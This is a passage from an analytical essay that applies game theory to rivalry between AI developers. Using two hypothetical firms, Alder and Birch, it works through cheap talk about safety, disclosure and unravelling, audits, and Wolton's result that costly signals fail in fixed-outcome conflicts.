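If Birch believes that Alder has become more careful, Birch also invests more in safety. Being careful slows Alder down, so Birch can win while cutting fewer corners. When η is below 1, losing is also less bad for Birch, because Alder's system is less likely to cause a disaster.

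Alder benefits from this response because a more careful Birch is slower, which makes Alder more likely to win. When η is below 1, Alder also benefits from Birch's system being safer if Birch wins. Every developer therefore wants its rival to believe it is careful, regardless of its capability or actual safety investment. If Birch believed a costless claim of full safety, even a developer with no safety team would make one. Birch therefore does best to ignore such claims, and cheap talk about safety carries no information in this model.

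Alder cannot make Birch give up by looking fast, because Birch cannot leave the race in this model. The same equation shows that Birch instead cuts safety when Alder seems more likely to win. Boasting about speed makes more sense when a discouraged rival can drop out, which is what Khrushchev hoped the United States would do.

States bargaining to avoid war have a similar incentive to misrepresent themselves, although they are usually tempted to overstate their strength or resolve. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay prove results for any bargaining procedure in which either side can refuse a settlement and fight. If states are unsure only about each other's costs of fighting, some procedures always avoid war, but their payoffs cannot depend on what either state privately knows, because each state would then claim whatever costs got it better terms. If states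 are unsure about each other's strength and the costs of fighting are low enough, no such procedure can rule out war.

Applying this to AI is an interpretation that assumes the developers are bargaining over something, such as a joint slowdown, and that each is free to walk away and race. Capability would then correspond to strength, and hidden capability could be an obstacle to agreement that is harder to overcome than hidden attitudes towards racing.

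### What would a believed lie be worth?

A simple case shows how strong the temptation is. Alder and Birch know they have equal capabilities, and the loser gets nothing (η = 1). If neither can convince the other of anything, each invests 2/m in safety. Birch might instead become certain that Alder invests 1, either because Alder has proved an irrevocable commitment or because Birch believes a false claim. The figures come from solving the race model's equations for this case, which Emery-Xu and colleagues do not consider.

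| Decisiveness (m) | What happens | Alder's safety | Birch's safety | Alder's payoff | Birch's payoff | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No claim believed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Alder proves s = 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 4 | Birch believes a lie | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 20 | No claim believed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 20 | Alder proves s = 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.058 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
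| 20 | Birch believes a lie | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

At m = 4, Birch raises its own safety to 0.80 if it believes Alder is fully careful. Alder then wins 31 percent of the time if it is committed to full safety, but if it has lied, it can drop its safety to 0.67, which puts it slightly ahead and lets it win 63 percent of the time.

Lying becomes much more tempting as the race becomes more decisive. A believed lie gives Alder about 1.7 times the honest payoff at m = 4 and nearly 14 times at m = 20. Proving full safety adds 25 percent to Alder's payoff at m = 4 but only 16 percent at m = 20. At m = 20, Alder could do somewhat better by proving a lower safety level. The best level is about 0.29, which yields a payoff of 0.064, or 28 percent more than the honest payoff. With equal rivals and η = 1, proof can never add more than 28 percent, however decisive the race is.

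If Alder proves that it has committed to full safety, most of the benefit goes to Birch. At m = 20, the proven commitment cuts the disaster risk from 0.90 to 0.13, but it raises Alder's payoff by less than 0.01 and Birch's by 0.76. This is because Alder gives up its speed, and Birch wins the race with a system that is now fairly safe.

When Birch believes Alder's lie, the disaster risk also falls, and even Birch does slightly better than when it believes nothing. The damage occurs because Birch knows Alder could lie and so ignores even true claims of safety, which leads both developers to go back to cutting corners.

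The payoff of 0.68 measures the temptation to lie. It doesn't predict what would happen, because Birch would have no reason to keep believing a claim that every developer would make. The race is also played only once, whereas a real company that lied about its safety work could lose employees, customers or a later agreement when the truth came out. The rivals here are exactly equal, which makes a small change in speed especially valuable.

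The figures for proof depend on Birch seeing Alder's commitment perfectly before choosing its own safety level. According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the advantage of moving first disappears if the other player observes the move with even slight error. If Birch is sure that Alder will invest 0.1 and an audit reports 0.29, Birch attributes the difference to audit error. Alder then gains nothing by investing more than 0.1, so Birch's expectation is correct. Since any audit of an AI company will contain some error, proof could be worth even less to Alder than the table implies.

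### When talk can prevent an arms race

Statements between rivals can sometimes be useful even when lying carries no direct penalty. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. Each country knows how great a burden arming would be for itself, but not for its rival. This burden may be political or moral as well as financial. Each country would most likely prefer that neither side armed, but there is a small chance that it would arm whatever the other did.

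A few countries that always arm can be enough to start an arms race. Suppose, for illustration, that a country loses 10 if it stays unarmed while its rival arms, and gains 0.5, minus the cost of arming, if it alone arms. That cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Countries with costs below 0.5, about 6 percent of them, always arm. A country with a cost of 1 would stay unarmed if it were sure its rival would too, but a 6 percent chance that the rival arms is enough to make it arm. That raises the share that arms to 14 percent, which leads countries with slightly higher costs to arm as well. The share climbs to 22 percent, then 33 percent, and eventually every country arms. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever low-cost countries are common enough, as they are here.

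Baliga and Sjöström consider a version in which each country calls itself a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to arm. They find an equilibrium in which these messages carry information, because some countries care more about knowing what their rival will do than about calming it. The game theorist Robert Aumann had objected that every country in such a game would say "dove", since each wants its rival to stay unarmed.

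In equilibrium, with the numbers above, countries with costs above about 3.1 call themselves doves and stay unarmed if the other country does the same. Countries with costs below about 1.5 also call themselves doves, but then arm. Those in between call themselves hawks. Two hawks both stay unarmed, since each has revealed that it is not among the countries that always arm. A hawk and a dove both arm. A country in the middle group provokes more rivals into arming by calling itself a hawk, but once messages are exchanged it knows exactly what the other country will do.

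Without talk, both countries always arm. With talk, both arm 36 percent of the time and neither arms 41 percent of the time. If the gain from being the only one armed falls from 0.5 to 0.01, both arm only about 4 percent of the time. The most aggressive countries also call themselves doves, so the word doesn't prove good intentions. It still works because moderately aggressive countries don't use it, and most of the countries that do are sincere.

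Baliga and Sjöström give examples of sincere and insincere doves. In 1912 Britain sincerely sought a pause in battleship building, but Germany took a hawkish stance. In 1935 Hitler accepted a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, with no intention of respecting it.

This kind of talk helps only when nearly every player would hold back if it were sure of its rival's restraint. It fails in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better to arm even against an unarmed rival. The race between equals in the table is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If Birch really invested 1 at m = 20, Alder would get 0.50 by matching it and 0.81 by investing only 0.86. At η = 1, two equal developers can sustain full safety only if m is 2 or less. Whether talking could help AI developers avoid a race therefore depends on whether each would prefer to be careful once it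 was confident that the others were. Applying the result to them also assumes that they make something like a single choice between restraint and racing.

Statements about intentions can also be informative because of the reactions they risk provoking. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models crises in which a threatened state can give in, stand firm, find allies, build arms or strike first. Diplomatic statements can then change what an adversary believes about a state's intentions, even if making them uses no resources. A threat may provoke countermeasures, so a state that cares little about the issue has a reason to keep quiet.

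Talk by a third party can also do harm. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström model a conflict between two countries in which an extremist wants one country to be aggressive and knows how aggressive its leader is inclined to be. If each side responds to expected aggression with more aggression, the extremist's public provocations can make both sides more hostile. Even the extremist's silence increases hostility, because it suggests that the leader is not a moderate whom a provocation would have frightened into aggression. By analogy, an adviser or investor who wanted a company to race might push it to do so by publicly alarming its rival, provided people believed that the adviser or investor knew the managers' real views.

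### Why silence should be bad news

Once a system is finished, test records may prove how much safety work went into it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people who can freely prove such facts may end up revealing all of them.

Suppose customers pay more for a system the safer they expect it to be, and consider every safety level from 0 to 1 equally likely. If no developer reveals its level, customers expect 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by proving its level. Customers then know that silent developers average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by proving theirs too. Each developer does so to avoid being mistaken for a less safe one. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain from proof and customers assume that any silent developer is at 0.

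If unravelling worked for AI safety, developers would disclose without being forced to. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) relies on a mild form of the argument, that a developer can earn more trust by describing how it uses unreleased models and what safeguards it applies than by revealing nothing. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, which suggests that they do not yet lose enough by staying silent about safety.

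### Costly proof and missing proof

Some developers may stay silent because proving their safety is expensive. In the example, if proof costs as much as a developer would gain from a 0.1 rise in customers' estimate of its safety, developers with safety below 0.2 stay silent, and customers correctly expect silent developers to average 0.1. If the cost rises to 0.25, the less careful half stay silent, and above 0.5 nobody discloses.

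*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that everyone may still disclose despite the cost if the possible outcomes include enough extremely bad ones. A developer weighs the cost of proof against how much better it is than the average silent developer. In the example, this difference shrinks to almost nothing for the least careful developers, so they stay silent. If some silent developers might be disastrously bad, even a mediocre one is far better than the average of those below it and will pay to prove it. Customers who thought that some AI companies were risking catastrophe could therefore make silence cost more than disclosure, but only if they punished silence in proportion to the danger.

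Alder has less reason to pay for proof of its safety investment when the audience is a rival than when it is customers. In the race between equals at m = 20, the best possible proof raises Alder's payoff by 1.4 percent of the prize, so Alder would refuse an audit that cost 2 percent. Society could lose a great deal from that refusal, because proof would sharply reduce the risk of disaster.

Unravelling also fails when the audience cannot tell whether a silent developer has any proof. Suppose a quarter of developers have no usable evidence, however careful they are, and cannot prove that they lack it. Customers then expect a silent developer to be at about 0.33, so developers with worse results stay silent and are mistaken for those without evidence. If only 4 percent lack evidence, developers below about 0.17 can still do this. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes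 this failure of unravelling as a common theme in research on disclosure.

This problem is especially plausible for AI. Askell and colleagues note that companies may themselves have inaccurate information about their products' safety, and that the decisions of neural networks are hard to explain. A developer that says it has no reliable measure of some risk may be telling the truth or hiding a bad result. Rules that require certain tests would make silence easier to interpret, because everyone would know the results existed.

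Bertomeu and colleagues treat missing evidence as an infinite cost of disclosure, which lets them analyse both obstacles together. When they fitted their model to earnings forecasts by company managers, a substantial share of the forecasts brought bad news. This shouldn't happen if every company faces the same known cost and reveals only news good enough to justify it. The model fits the forecasts better if the cost varies between companies and each company knows its own. Competitors' reactions are one source of this cost, so a company's silence could mean that it is careless or just that disclosure would tell its rivals too much.

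### Proof that reveals too much

Safety records can also reveal capability. If Birch sees that Alder performs at 0.5 and Alder proves a safety investment of 0.5, Birch can add the two and learn that Alder's capability is 1. In practice, safety disclosures reveal capability less precisely. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends publishing benchmark results so that outsiders can notice sudden jumps in what unreleased models can do, and rivals could read the same results.

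Unravelling begins with the most careful developers, who gain the most from proving how careful they are. In the private-information race, they are also the most capable developers, who lose the most when everyone's capability becomes public. If they keep quiet to protect their lead, unravelling could stop before it starts, because silence would no longer signal carelessness and the developers below them would have less reason to disclose.

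Sometimes a player can also use what it learns against the player that revealed it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example from war. A country could prove that its army is strong by admitting a rival's inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The rival won't attack while it has to guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Once it knows the weak point, it will attack. If the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a peace offer too small for a strong country to accept, and the strong country fights rather than let the inspectors in. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives a commercial equivalent, in which a buyer reveals how much a product is worth to her before the seller names a final price.

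*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that outside evaluators can test a developer's AI safeguards better if they know its filter thresholds and the details of its misuse classifiers. The same information would help an attacker get past the safeguards. Sharing only a list of safeguards is less risky, but it gives much weaker evidence that they work.

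### Choosing to be unpredictable

A player can benefit from secrecy even if it starts with nothing to hide. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that begin with no private information, choose how much to arm and then bargain. Across a large class of such models, the states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their arms, even though this creates a risk of war. If one state were known to arm heavily, its rival would offer generous terms to avoid a fight. The first state could then save the expense of arming and still accept those terms. Once the rival expected this, it would stop offering them, and the first state would again have a reason to arm, so no fully predictable choice is stable.

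Meirowitz and Sartori's result closely resembles the case of a developer that wins its rival's trust and then cuts corners, but it concerns bargaining before a war. It would carry over to AI only if developers negotiated, perhaps over a merger or a shared pause, after secretly choosing how much safety work to do. In the race between equals, developers don't negotiate, and each can predict the other's choice exactly. Meirowitz and Sartori use their result to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure might sometimes have served both sides better. In their example, the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly sharing its true missile capabilities in the 1950s.

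### Showing less, or showing fewer people

A developer may be able to prove its safety work without revealing everything else. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes graded levels of disclosure that separate the evidence for a claim from the capabilities behind it. Researchers could publish results with the dangerous details removed, share the full materials only with vetted outsiders, or register what they are withholding and release it when the risk has fallen. With registration, the audience at least learns that evidence exists. Developers could also give commercially sensitive facts to a government, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers low-risk if the government can keep them secure.

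DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a more ambitious solution, in which each player reveals its secrets only to players that have made suitable commitments in return. The country with the weak point could then admit inspectors only if its rival was bound not to attack. They prove that such conditional disclosure can make efficient agreements possible where simply choosing whether to reveal or conceal cannot. But DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that players can verify each other's commitments completely, as computer programs might by reading each other's code, and they acknowledge that current systems cannot do this.

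Confidential inspection also loses part of the benefit of proof. A regulator that learns Alder's safety level can punish Alder for cutting corners, but Birch becomes more careful only if it finds out that Alder is careful. The regulator would therefore have to tell Birch something about the result, and Birch would have to believe it.

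## Can a costly signal work when the conflict is all or nothing?

A developer that cannot prove a claim to a rival might try to make it credible by spending money. Political scientists have studied this strategy mostly for countries close to war. Wolton proved that it never works before a fixed-outcome conflict, which is one whose possible results do not depend on earlier offers.

The result bears on a puzzle about war set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Suppose two countries dispute $100, and fighting would cost each $20. If each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, each expects $50 − $20 = $30 from a war, and both would do better with any division that gave each more than $30. Because war is costly, such a deal exists under very broad conditions. Countries can still fail to reach it, because each knows its own willingness to fight better than its rival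 does. A country ends up at war if it demands too much and gives up more than it had to if it demands too little. Fearon shows that a country with little to fear from war does best by accepting some risk of it.

Asking the other side whether it would fight doesn't help. In Fearon's model, the better-informed country can announce anything before its rival makes a demand. However willing it is to fight, its best announcement is the one that leads to the smallest demand, so its rival learns nothing. Unless the rival picks its demand at random, the demand and the risk of war are the same as they would be without the announcement. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there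 is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Fearon expected costly acts, such as building weapons or mobilising troops, to be more informative if a less determined country would be unwilling to take them. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* presents the same textbook view. Philip Arena examined the idea in a 2013 working paper, assuming that the winner of a war takes everything and that the signal is a yes-or-no choice. Wolton extended the analysis to signals of any size and to many more kinds of conflict.

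### The model

Wolton's model has two players, a sender and a receiver, who disagree over how to divide something. It has four steps.

1. The sender learns how much a conflict would cost it. The receiver knows only how likely each possible cost is.
2. The sender chooses how much to spend on a signal.
3. The receiver sees the signal and makes a single offer.
4. The sender accepts the offer or starts a conflict, which costs both sides something and whose outcome is a lottery.

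The signal could be a military parade or a missile test before a war, or a trade union's leaflets and posters before a strike. Larger signals cost more, and each increase costs most for senders who would suffer most from a conflict. A similar difference in cost allows Spence's workers to separate. Wolton includes this difference to give signalling a good chance of working, and for the same reason puts no limits on what the receiver may believe after an unexpected signal.

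Further conditions ensure that the receiver has something useful to learn. For every type of sender, there is an offer that the sender would accept and the receiver would prefer to fighting. But without any information, the receiver's best offer carries some risk of conflict.

Under Wolton's Proposition 1, all types of sender send the same signal in every fixed-outcome conflict. Only these pooling equilibria exist, for any distribution of costs, any fixed set of outcomes and any attitude to risk. Since the signal changes nothing, no type spends anything on it.

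### Why nobody pays to be recognised

A case with two types of sender shows why. The prize is worth 1. An offer states the share the receiver would keep, and the sender wants that share to be low. In a conflict, each side has an even chance of taking everything, so the receiver's share averages 0.5. The conflict costs the sender either 0.1 or 0.3, depending on its type.

A low-cost sender therefore expects −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6 from a conflict and accepts any offer that leaves the receiver 0.6 or less. A high-cost sender expects −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 and accepts up to 0.8. A receiver who knew the sender's type would ask for exactly 0.6 or 0.8, which Wolton calls the compromise offers.

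| Sender's cost of conflict | Payoff if the receiver thinks the cost is 0.1 | Payoff if the receiver thinks the cost is 0.3 | Gain from seeming low-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 (accepts 0.6) | −0.6 (refuses 0.8 and fights) | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 (accepts 0.6) | −0.8 (accepts 0.8) | 0.2 |

To separate the two types, a signal would have to lower the high-cost sender's payoff by at least 0.2, because otherwise that sender would imitate the low-cost one. The signal would also have to lower the low-cost sender's payoff by some amount. But the low-cost sender gets −0.6 whatever the receiver believes, so it won't accept any loss to be recognised.

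Wolton proves the general result by comparing types two at a time, but there is a shorter argument. Suppose several types send the same costly signal, and consider the one with the lowest cost of conflict. The receiver never offers more than the minimum this type would accept to avoid conflict, so the type gets what it would get by fighting, minus the cost of the signal. It could avoid that cost by sending nothing and fighting if necessary. Therefore, no group of types can send a costly signal in equilibrium.

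Only the receiver loses from this silence. Suppose a conflict would reduce the receiver's payoff by 0.1, and one sender in four is low-cost. If the receiver asks for 0.6, everyone accepts. If it asks for 0.8, three in four accept and the fourth fights, so it averages 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70. The receiver does better to ask for 0.8, even though a quarter of disputes then end in conflict. If it knew each sender's type, it would average 0.75. Knowing would therefore be worth up to 0.05 to the receiver, but would make neither type of sender better off.

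One criticism of bargaining theories of war is that countries should have resolved their uncertainty by the time they are about to fight. Wolton answers that nothing the sender does before the final offer need be informative, and that only its decision whether to fight reveals anything. But Wolton acknowledges an important limitation, that no sender in the equilibrium spends anything on signals. Real countries do hold parades and mobilise troops, though some of this spending has other uses. The dissertation *Signaling or Safeguarding* argues that mobilisation also prepares a country for war.

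### What Spence's workers have to gain

In the earlier example of Spence's model, being recognised as productive raised a worker's wage from 1 to 2, so she was willing to pay for the education that got her recognised. If she could always earn 2 by working for herself, she would refuse any lower wage and have no reason to study. The low-cost sender is in a similar position, because conflict is worth as much to it as the offer it would get if the receiver recognised it as low-cost.

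Spence's employers also pay recognised workers everything they produce. Wolton's receiver faces no competition and makes a final offer, which lets it keep all the savings from avoiding a conflict. The sender might gain from recognition if it had more bargaining power.

Wolton examines two ways of giving the sender some bargaining power. In one, chance decides which side makes the final offer, and signalling still fails. With the numbers above, a sender that makes the offer leaves the receiver 0.4, which is what the receiver expects from a conflict. That offer doesn't depend on the sender's type or signal. When the receiver makes the offer, the original argument applies.

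In the other case, the settlement falls between what the two sides would propose, and signals can then be informative. The table assumes that any signal costs the high-cost sender three times as much as it costs the low-cost sender. The receiver's bargaining power is 1 if the receiver gets its way completely and 0 if the sender does.

| Receiver's bargaining power | Settlement if known to be low-cost | Settlement if known to be high-cost | Low-cost sender's gain from recognition | High-cost sender's gain from imitation | Can a signal separate them? |
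|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.18 | No |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | No |

When the two sides are equally powerful, a signal can separate the types but prevents no conflict, because a low-cost sender mistaken for a high-cost one would accept the 0.60 it was offered. Wolton proves that this holds whenever settlements vary so little that no type would refuse the terms meant for another. When the receiver's power is 0.7, the signal does prevent a conflict, because the low-cost sender would refuse an offer of 0.68. Above 0.75, there is no signal that the low-cost sender would send and the high-cost sender would not. In this example, signalling therefore prevents conflict only when the receiver is somewhat, but not much, more powerful than the sender.

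In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager (2013) concludes that even demands may be informative when the gains from peace are shared, and contrasts this with bargaining in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

### A receiver with few offers to choose from

The proof also requires the receiver to match its offer exactly to what it learns. Wolton makes this condition explicit in a later version of the paper, *Decentralized Information transmission in the shadow of conflict*, dated 2019 and last revised in 2023. When the receiver can adjust its response perfectly, sunk-cost signals never transmit information, though public commitments and military build-ups sometimes can. The paper contrasts these results with the case where the receiver can make only a limited number of offers.

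The earlier numbers show why the limit could matter. Suppose the receiver can propose only an even split or 70 percent for itself. A low-cost sender gets −0.5 if the receiver recognises it and −0.6 if it has to fight, so recognition is now worth 0.1. A high-cost sender would gain 0.2 by imitating it. If a signal costs the low-cost sender 0.08 and the high-cost sender 0.24, only the low-cost sender sends it, and the receiver then offers each type a division it will accept. Without the signal, if one sender in four is low-cost, the receiver would ask for 70 percent and sometimes cause a conflict.

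This helps explain why Wolton's result differs from many earlier ones. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, point out that nearly all earlier models of crisis signalling treat the disputed good as indivisible, so a country can concede only all of it or none. If a determined rival's signal persuades the country to concede, the rival gets far more than the least it would accept instead of fighting, which gives it a good reason to send a costly signal. They argue that most disputed things, such as territory, can in principle be divided. When they allow the countries to bargain over shares, public commitments no longer reduce the risk of war by revealing information.

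An all-or-nothing prize therefore does not by itself make costly signals useless. Wolton's theorem applies when the winner of a fight gets a fixed prize, but the two sides could instead agree to divide it as finely as they like. If they cannot divide it at all, a costly signal may work.

### Alder and Birch at the negotiating table

Wolton does not discuss AI developers, so applying the theorem to them is an interpretation. Suppose Alder is the sender, and only Alder knows how much an all-out race would harm it through spending, exhausted staff and a damaged reputation. Birch, the receiver, proposes a pace of development for both companies and a division of the market. If Alder refuses, the two companies race and the winner takes the whole market.

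Under Wolton's assumptions, Alder could not convince Birch that it was ready to race by giving away an expensive product or spending heavily on publicity. If racing would cost Alder little, Alder could refuse a poor offer and do just as well as if Birch had believed it from the start. Birch would learn how ready Alder was only by seeing whether Alder accepted its offer.

If fear of a disaster is part of what makes Alder's managers want to avoid a race, they will accept a smaller share of the market the more worried they are, so Alder has a reason to hide its worry in these negotiations. This reverses the incentive in the race models, where every developer wants its rival to think it is careful. A company that was negotiating over a slowdown while preparing to race might want to seem both careful and reckless.

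Wolton shows that signals also fail when the sender's private information is about its chance of winning rather than its costs. Suppose everyone knows that a race would cost Alder 0.1, but only Alder knows whether its chance of winning is 50 or 30 percent. Birch's average share in a race is then 0.5 or 0.7, so the compromise offers are again 0.6 and 0.8. A strong Alder gains nothing by showing its strength, even through a demonstration that no weak company could fake. It can wait for Birch's offer and race if the offer is too low.

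None of this contradicts Fey and Ramsay's finding that some procedures always avoid war when states are unsure only about each other's costs. Such a procedure gives both sides acceptable terms without either having to reveal its costs.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The type in Wolton's model is a fixed characteristic of the sender, whereas Alder can change its safety investment after sending a signal. The theorem therefore does not rule out signalling safety investment. At most, it shows that developers cannot use sunk costs to signal their capability or willingness to race, which would have been indirect evidence about safety.

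Another problem is that nobody in Wolton's model makes decisions after the conflict begins. In the race models, the developers still have to choose how much to invest in safety, and Birch's choice depends on what it believes about Alder. A signal that changed Birch's beliefs could therefore help Alder even if the talks failed, as a believed lie did in the earlier race between equals. The step in Wolton's proof that makes the low-cost sender indifferent to recognition then no longer holds. Signalling could still fail, because less careful developers would want to send the same signal.

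Birch may also be unable to tailor its offer. A licence fee can take almost any value, but a proposal to pause training or merge two companies has few intermediate versions. Competition law generally prevents rivals from dividing a market, which rules out many of the offers available in the model. Side payments could make up for this if they were legal. The less finely Birch can adjust its terms, the more Alder might gain from a costly signal, as in the example with two possible offers.

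Both companies must also expect an agreement to last. In Wolton's model, accepting an offer settles the dispute. But Fearon shows that even with no private information, countries may fight if one expects to become weaker, because the other cannot commit not to demand more once it is stronger.

Suppose control of the market is worth 1 a year and each year's income is worth 10 percent less than the previous year's. Permanent control is then worth 10 today. Birch has a 50 percent chance of winning a race now but only a 20 percent chance from next year on, and a race would cost it 1. Racing now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If Birch waits, Alder could give it the entire market this year, worth 1, but would then leave it only 0.1 a year, worth another 0.9. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so Birch races even though it knows everything about Alder. A company that expected a rival to pull far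 ahead might reason the same way, and no signal from that rival about its present type would reassure it.

### Shared danger and outside audiences

Wolton's model has no disaster that harms both sides. Adding one to the earlier example shows that a race can be avoided even if the companies exchange no information. Suppose Alder has a one-in-four chance of being low-cost, and a race now adds an expected loss of 0.25 for each company, whatever Alder's type. A low-cost Alder then accepts an offer that leaves Birch 0.85, and a high-cost Alder would give up the whole market. If Birch asks for everything, a low-cost Alder races, and Birch gets 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.15. Birch would average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79, so it does better to ask for 0.85 and avoid a race for certain.

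This works only if Birch recognises the danger, and if the danger is the same for every type of Alder. If a low-cost Alder were also more reckless, a race against it would be worse for Birch. Birch would then have even more reason to offer acceptable terms, but Alder would have more reason to look reckless.

The model also leaves out everyone except the two negotiators. A real developer's investors, customers, employees or regulators might react to a signal that was useless against Birch. Suppose investors reward Alder if they believe it has low racing costs. Convincing them then gives Alder something it could not get by refusing Birch's offer. In the original example, if a signal costs the high-cost type three times as much, a reward of 0.1 is enough to make separation possible. The low-cost Alder pays 0.1 for the signal, while the high-cost Alder would have to pay 0.3 to gain 0.2 from Birch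 and 0.1 from investors. Birch can observe the same signal, so spending meant for investors could also prevent a race.

Customers or a regulator could instead reward evidence of caution. Signalling caution would weaken Alder's bargaining position with Birch, since a company that fears a race will settle for less. The reward would therefore have to compensate Alder for the worse terms as well as the cost of the signal.

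Third parties can also help without learning either side's secrets. Fey and Ramsay describe how subsidies from another country or an international organisation can settle disputes that the two sides could not reliably settle alone because each was unsure of the other's strength. The AI equivalent might be a government paying developers to accept a joint slowdown. A mediator with no money to offer could do less. Wolton cites work on mediation in which even the best procedure leaves some chance of war, because without that risk the participants would have no reason to tell the mediator the truth.

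## Do partial market shares make signals informative?

Letting the loser of a race keep some of its customers is not enough to make costly signals informative, because Wolton's pooling result covers every fixed-outcome conflict, including those that leave the loser with something.

In the earlier winner-take-all example, each side had an even chance of taking a prize worth 1, and a conflict cost the sender either 0.1 or 0.3. If the winner instead gets 0.7 and the loser 0.3, the receiver still averages 0.5 from a conflict. The compromise offers are therefore still 0.6 and 0.8, and a low-cost sender still gains nothing from being recognized. Adding an even split as a third possible outcome doesn't change any of this.

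A signal can work in this setting only if the conflict is offer-dependent, meaning that the receiver's offer still matters after the sender refuses it.

### When the offer outlives the fight

In Wolton's lobbying example, parliament either passes a contested bill as drafted or drops it. Suppose the government can choose the bill's size, from 0 to 1, and a bill passes half the time if an interest group campaigns against it. A group loses a if it accepts a bill of size a, and expects to lose a/2 plus the cost of its campaign, k, if it fights. It therefore accepts any bill up to 2k, which is 0.2 if its cost is 0.1 and 0.6 if its cost is 0.3.

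| Group's cost of conflict | Payoff if the government thinks the cost is 0.1 | Payoff if the government thinks the cost is 0.3 | Gain from seeming low-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 (accepts 0.2) | −0.4 (refuses 0.6 and fights) | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 (accepts 0.2) | −0.6 (accepts 0.6) | 0.4 |

A low-cost group can now benefit from being recognized as low-cost. If the government mistakes it for a high-cost group, the group faces a harsher bill, which may become law even if the group fights it.

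Suppose a signal of size s costs a group s × k. The low-cost group will send it if 0.1s is no more than 0.2, so s can be at most 2. The high-cost group won't imitate it if 0.3s is at least 0.4, so s must be at least 4/3. Any signal between 4/3 and 2 therefore separates the two types.

Both sides can benefit from signalling. Suppose one group in four is low-cost and a conflict costs the government 0.4. Without signals, the government's best proposal is 0.6, and a quarter of disputes end in conflict. A signal of 4/3 prevents these conflicts. It raises the government's average payoff from about 0.43 to 0.50 and the low-cost group's from −0.40 to −0.33, even after subtracting the signal's cost. But in another equilibrium the government ignores signals and nobody sends any, so separation is not guaranteed.

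The government's own cost of conflict must also be at least 0.3. If it proposed a bill of size 1 and the group fought it, the government would expect 0.5 minus that cost. If the cost were below 0.3, the government would prefer this to settling for 0.2, even if it knew the group was low-cost.

### Types that are too close together

Separation fails if the two possible costs are 0.2 and 0.3. The government would then propose 0.4 or 0.6. A low-cost group gains only 0.1 from being identified as low-cost, so it will send a signal of at most 0.5. A high-cost group would gain 0.2 by imitating it, so deterring it would take a signal of at least 0.67.

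The low-cost group always gains less from being recognized than the high-cost group would gain from imitating it, because the low-cost group can limit its loss by fighting. In this example it gains half as much, since a contested bill passes half the time. A signal can therefore separate the types only if it costs the low-cost group at most half what it costs the high-cost group. Because the cost of a signal is proportional to k, the lower cost of conflict can be at most half the higher one. More generally, the ratio of the lower cost of conflict to the higher can be no greater than the chance that the offer stands.

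Wolton's Proposition 2 gives the general condition for full separation. There must be gaps between the possible costs, and each neighbouring pair must have a difference in signals that is worthwhile for the lower-cost type but not for the higher-cost type. If the offer has a 50% chance of standing, each possible cost must be at least double the one below it, so at most four types can fit between 0.05 and 0.5.

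If the sender's cost can take any value in some range, full separation is impossible. Consider a group with a cost of 0.30 and neighbours at 0.29 and 0.31. If it imitated the group at 0.29, it would get a bill 0.02 smaller, so the extra signalling needed must cost it at least 0.02 to deter it. If it imitated the group at 0.31, it would face a bill 0.02 larger, but it would fight that bill and lose only 0.01 on average. It will therefore accept at most 0.01 in extra signalling costs to distinguish itself from that group. The extra signalling between one group and the next would have to cost at least 0.02 and at most 0.01, which is a contradiction. Wolton shows that the same contradiction arises in every offer-dependent conflict, provided the cost of signals changes smoothly.

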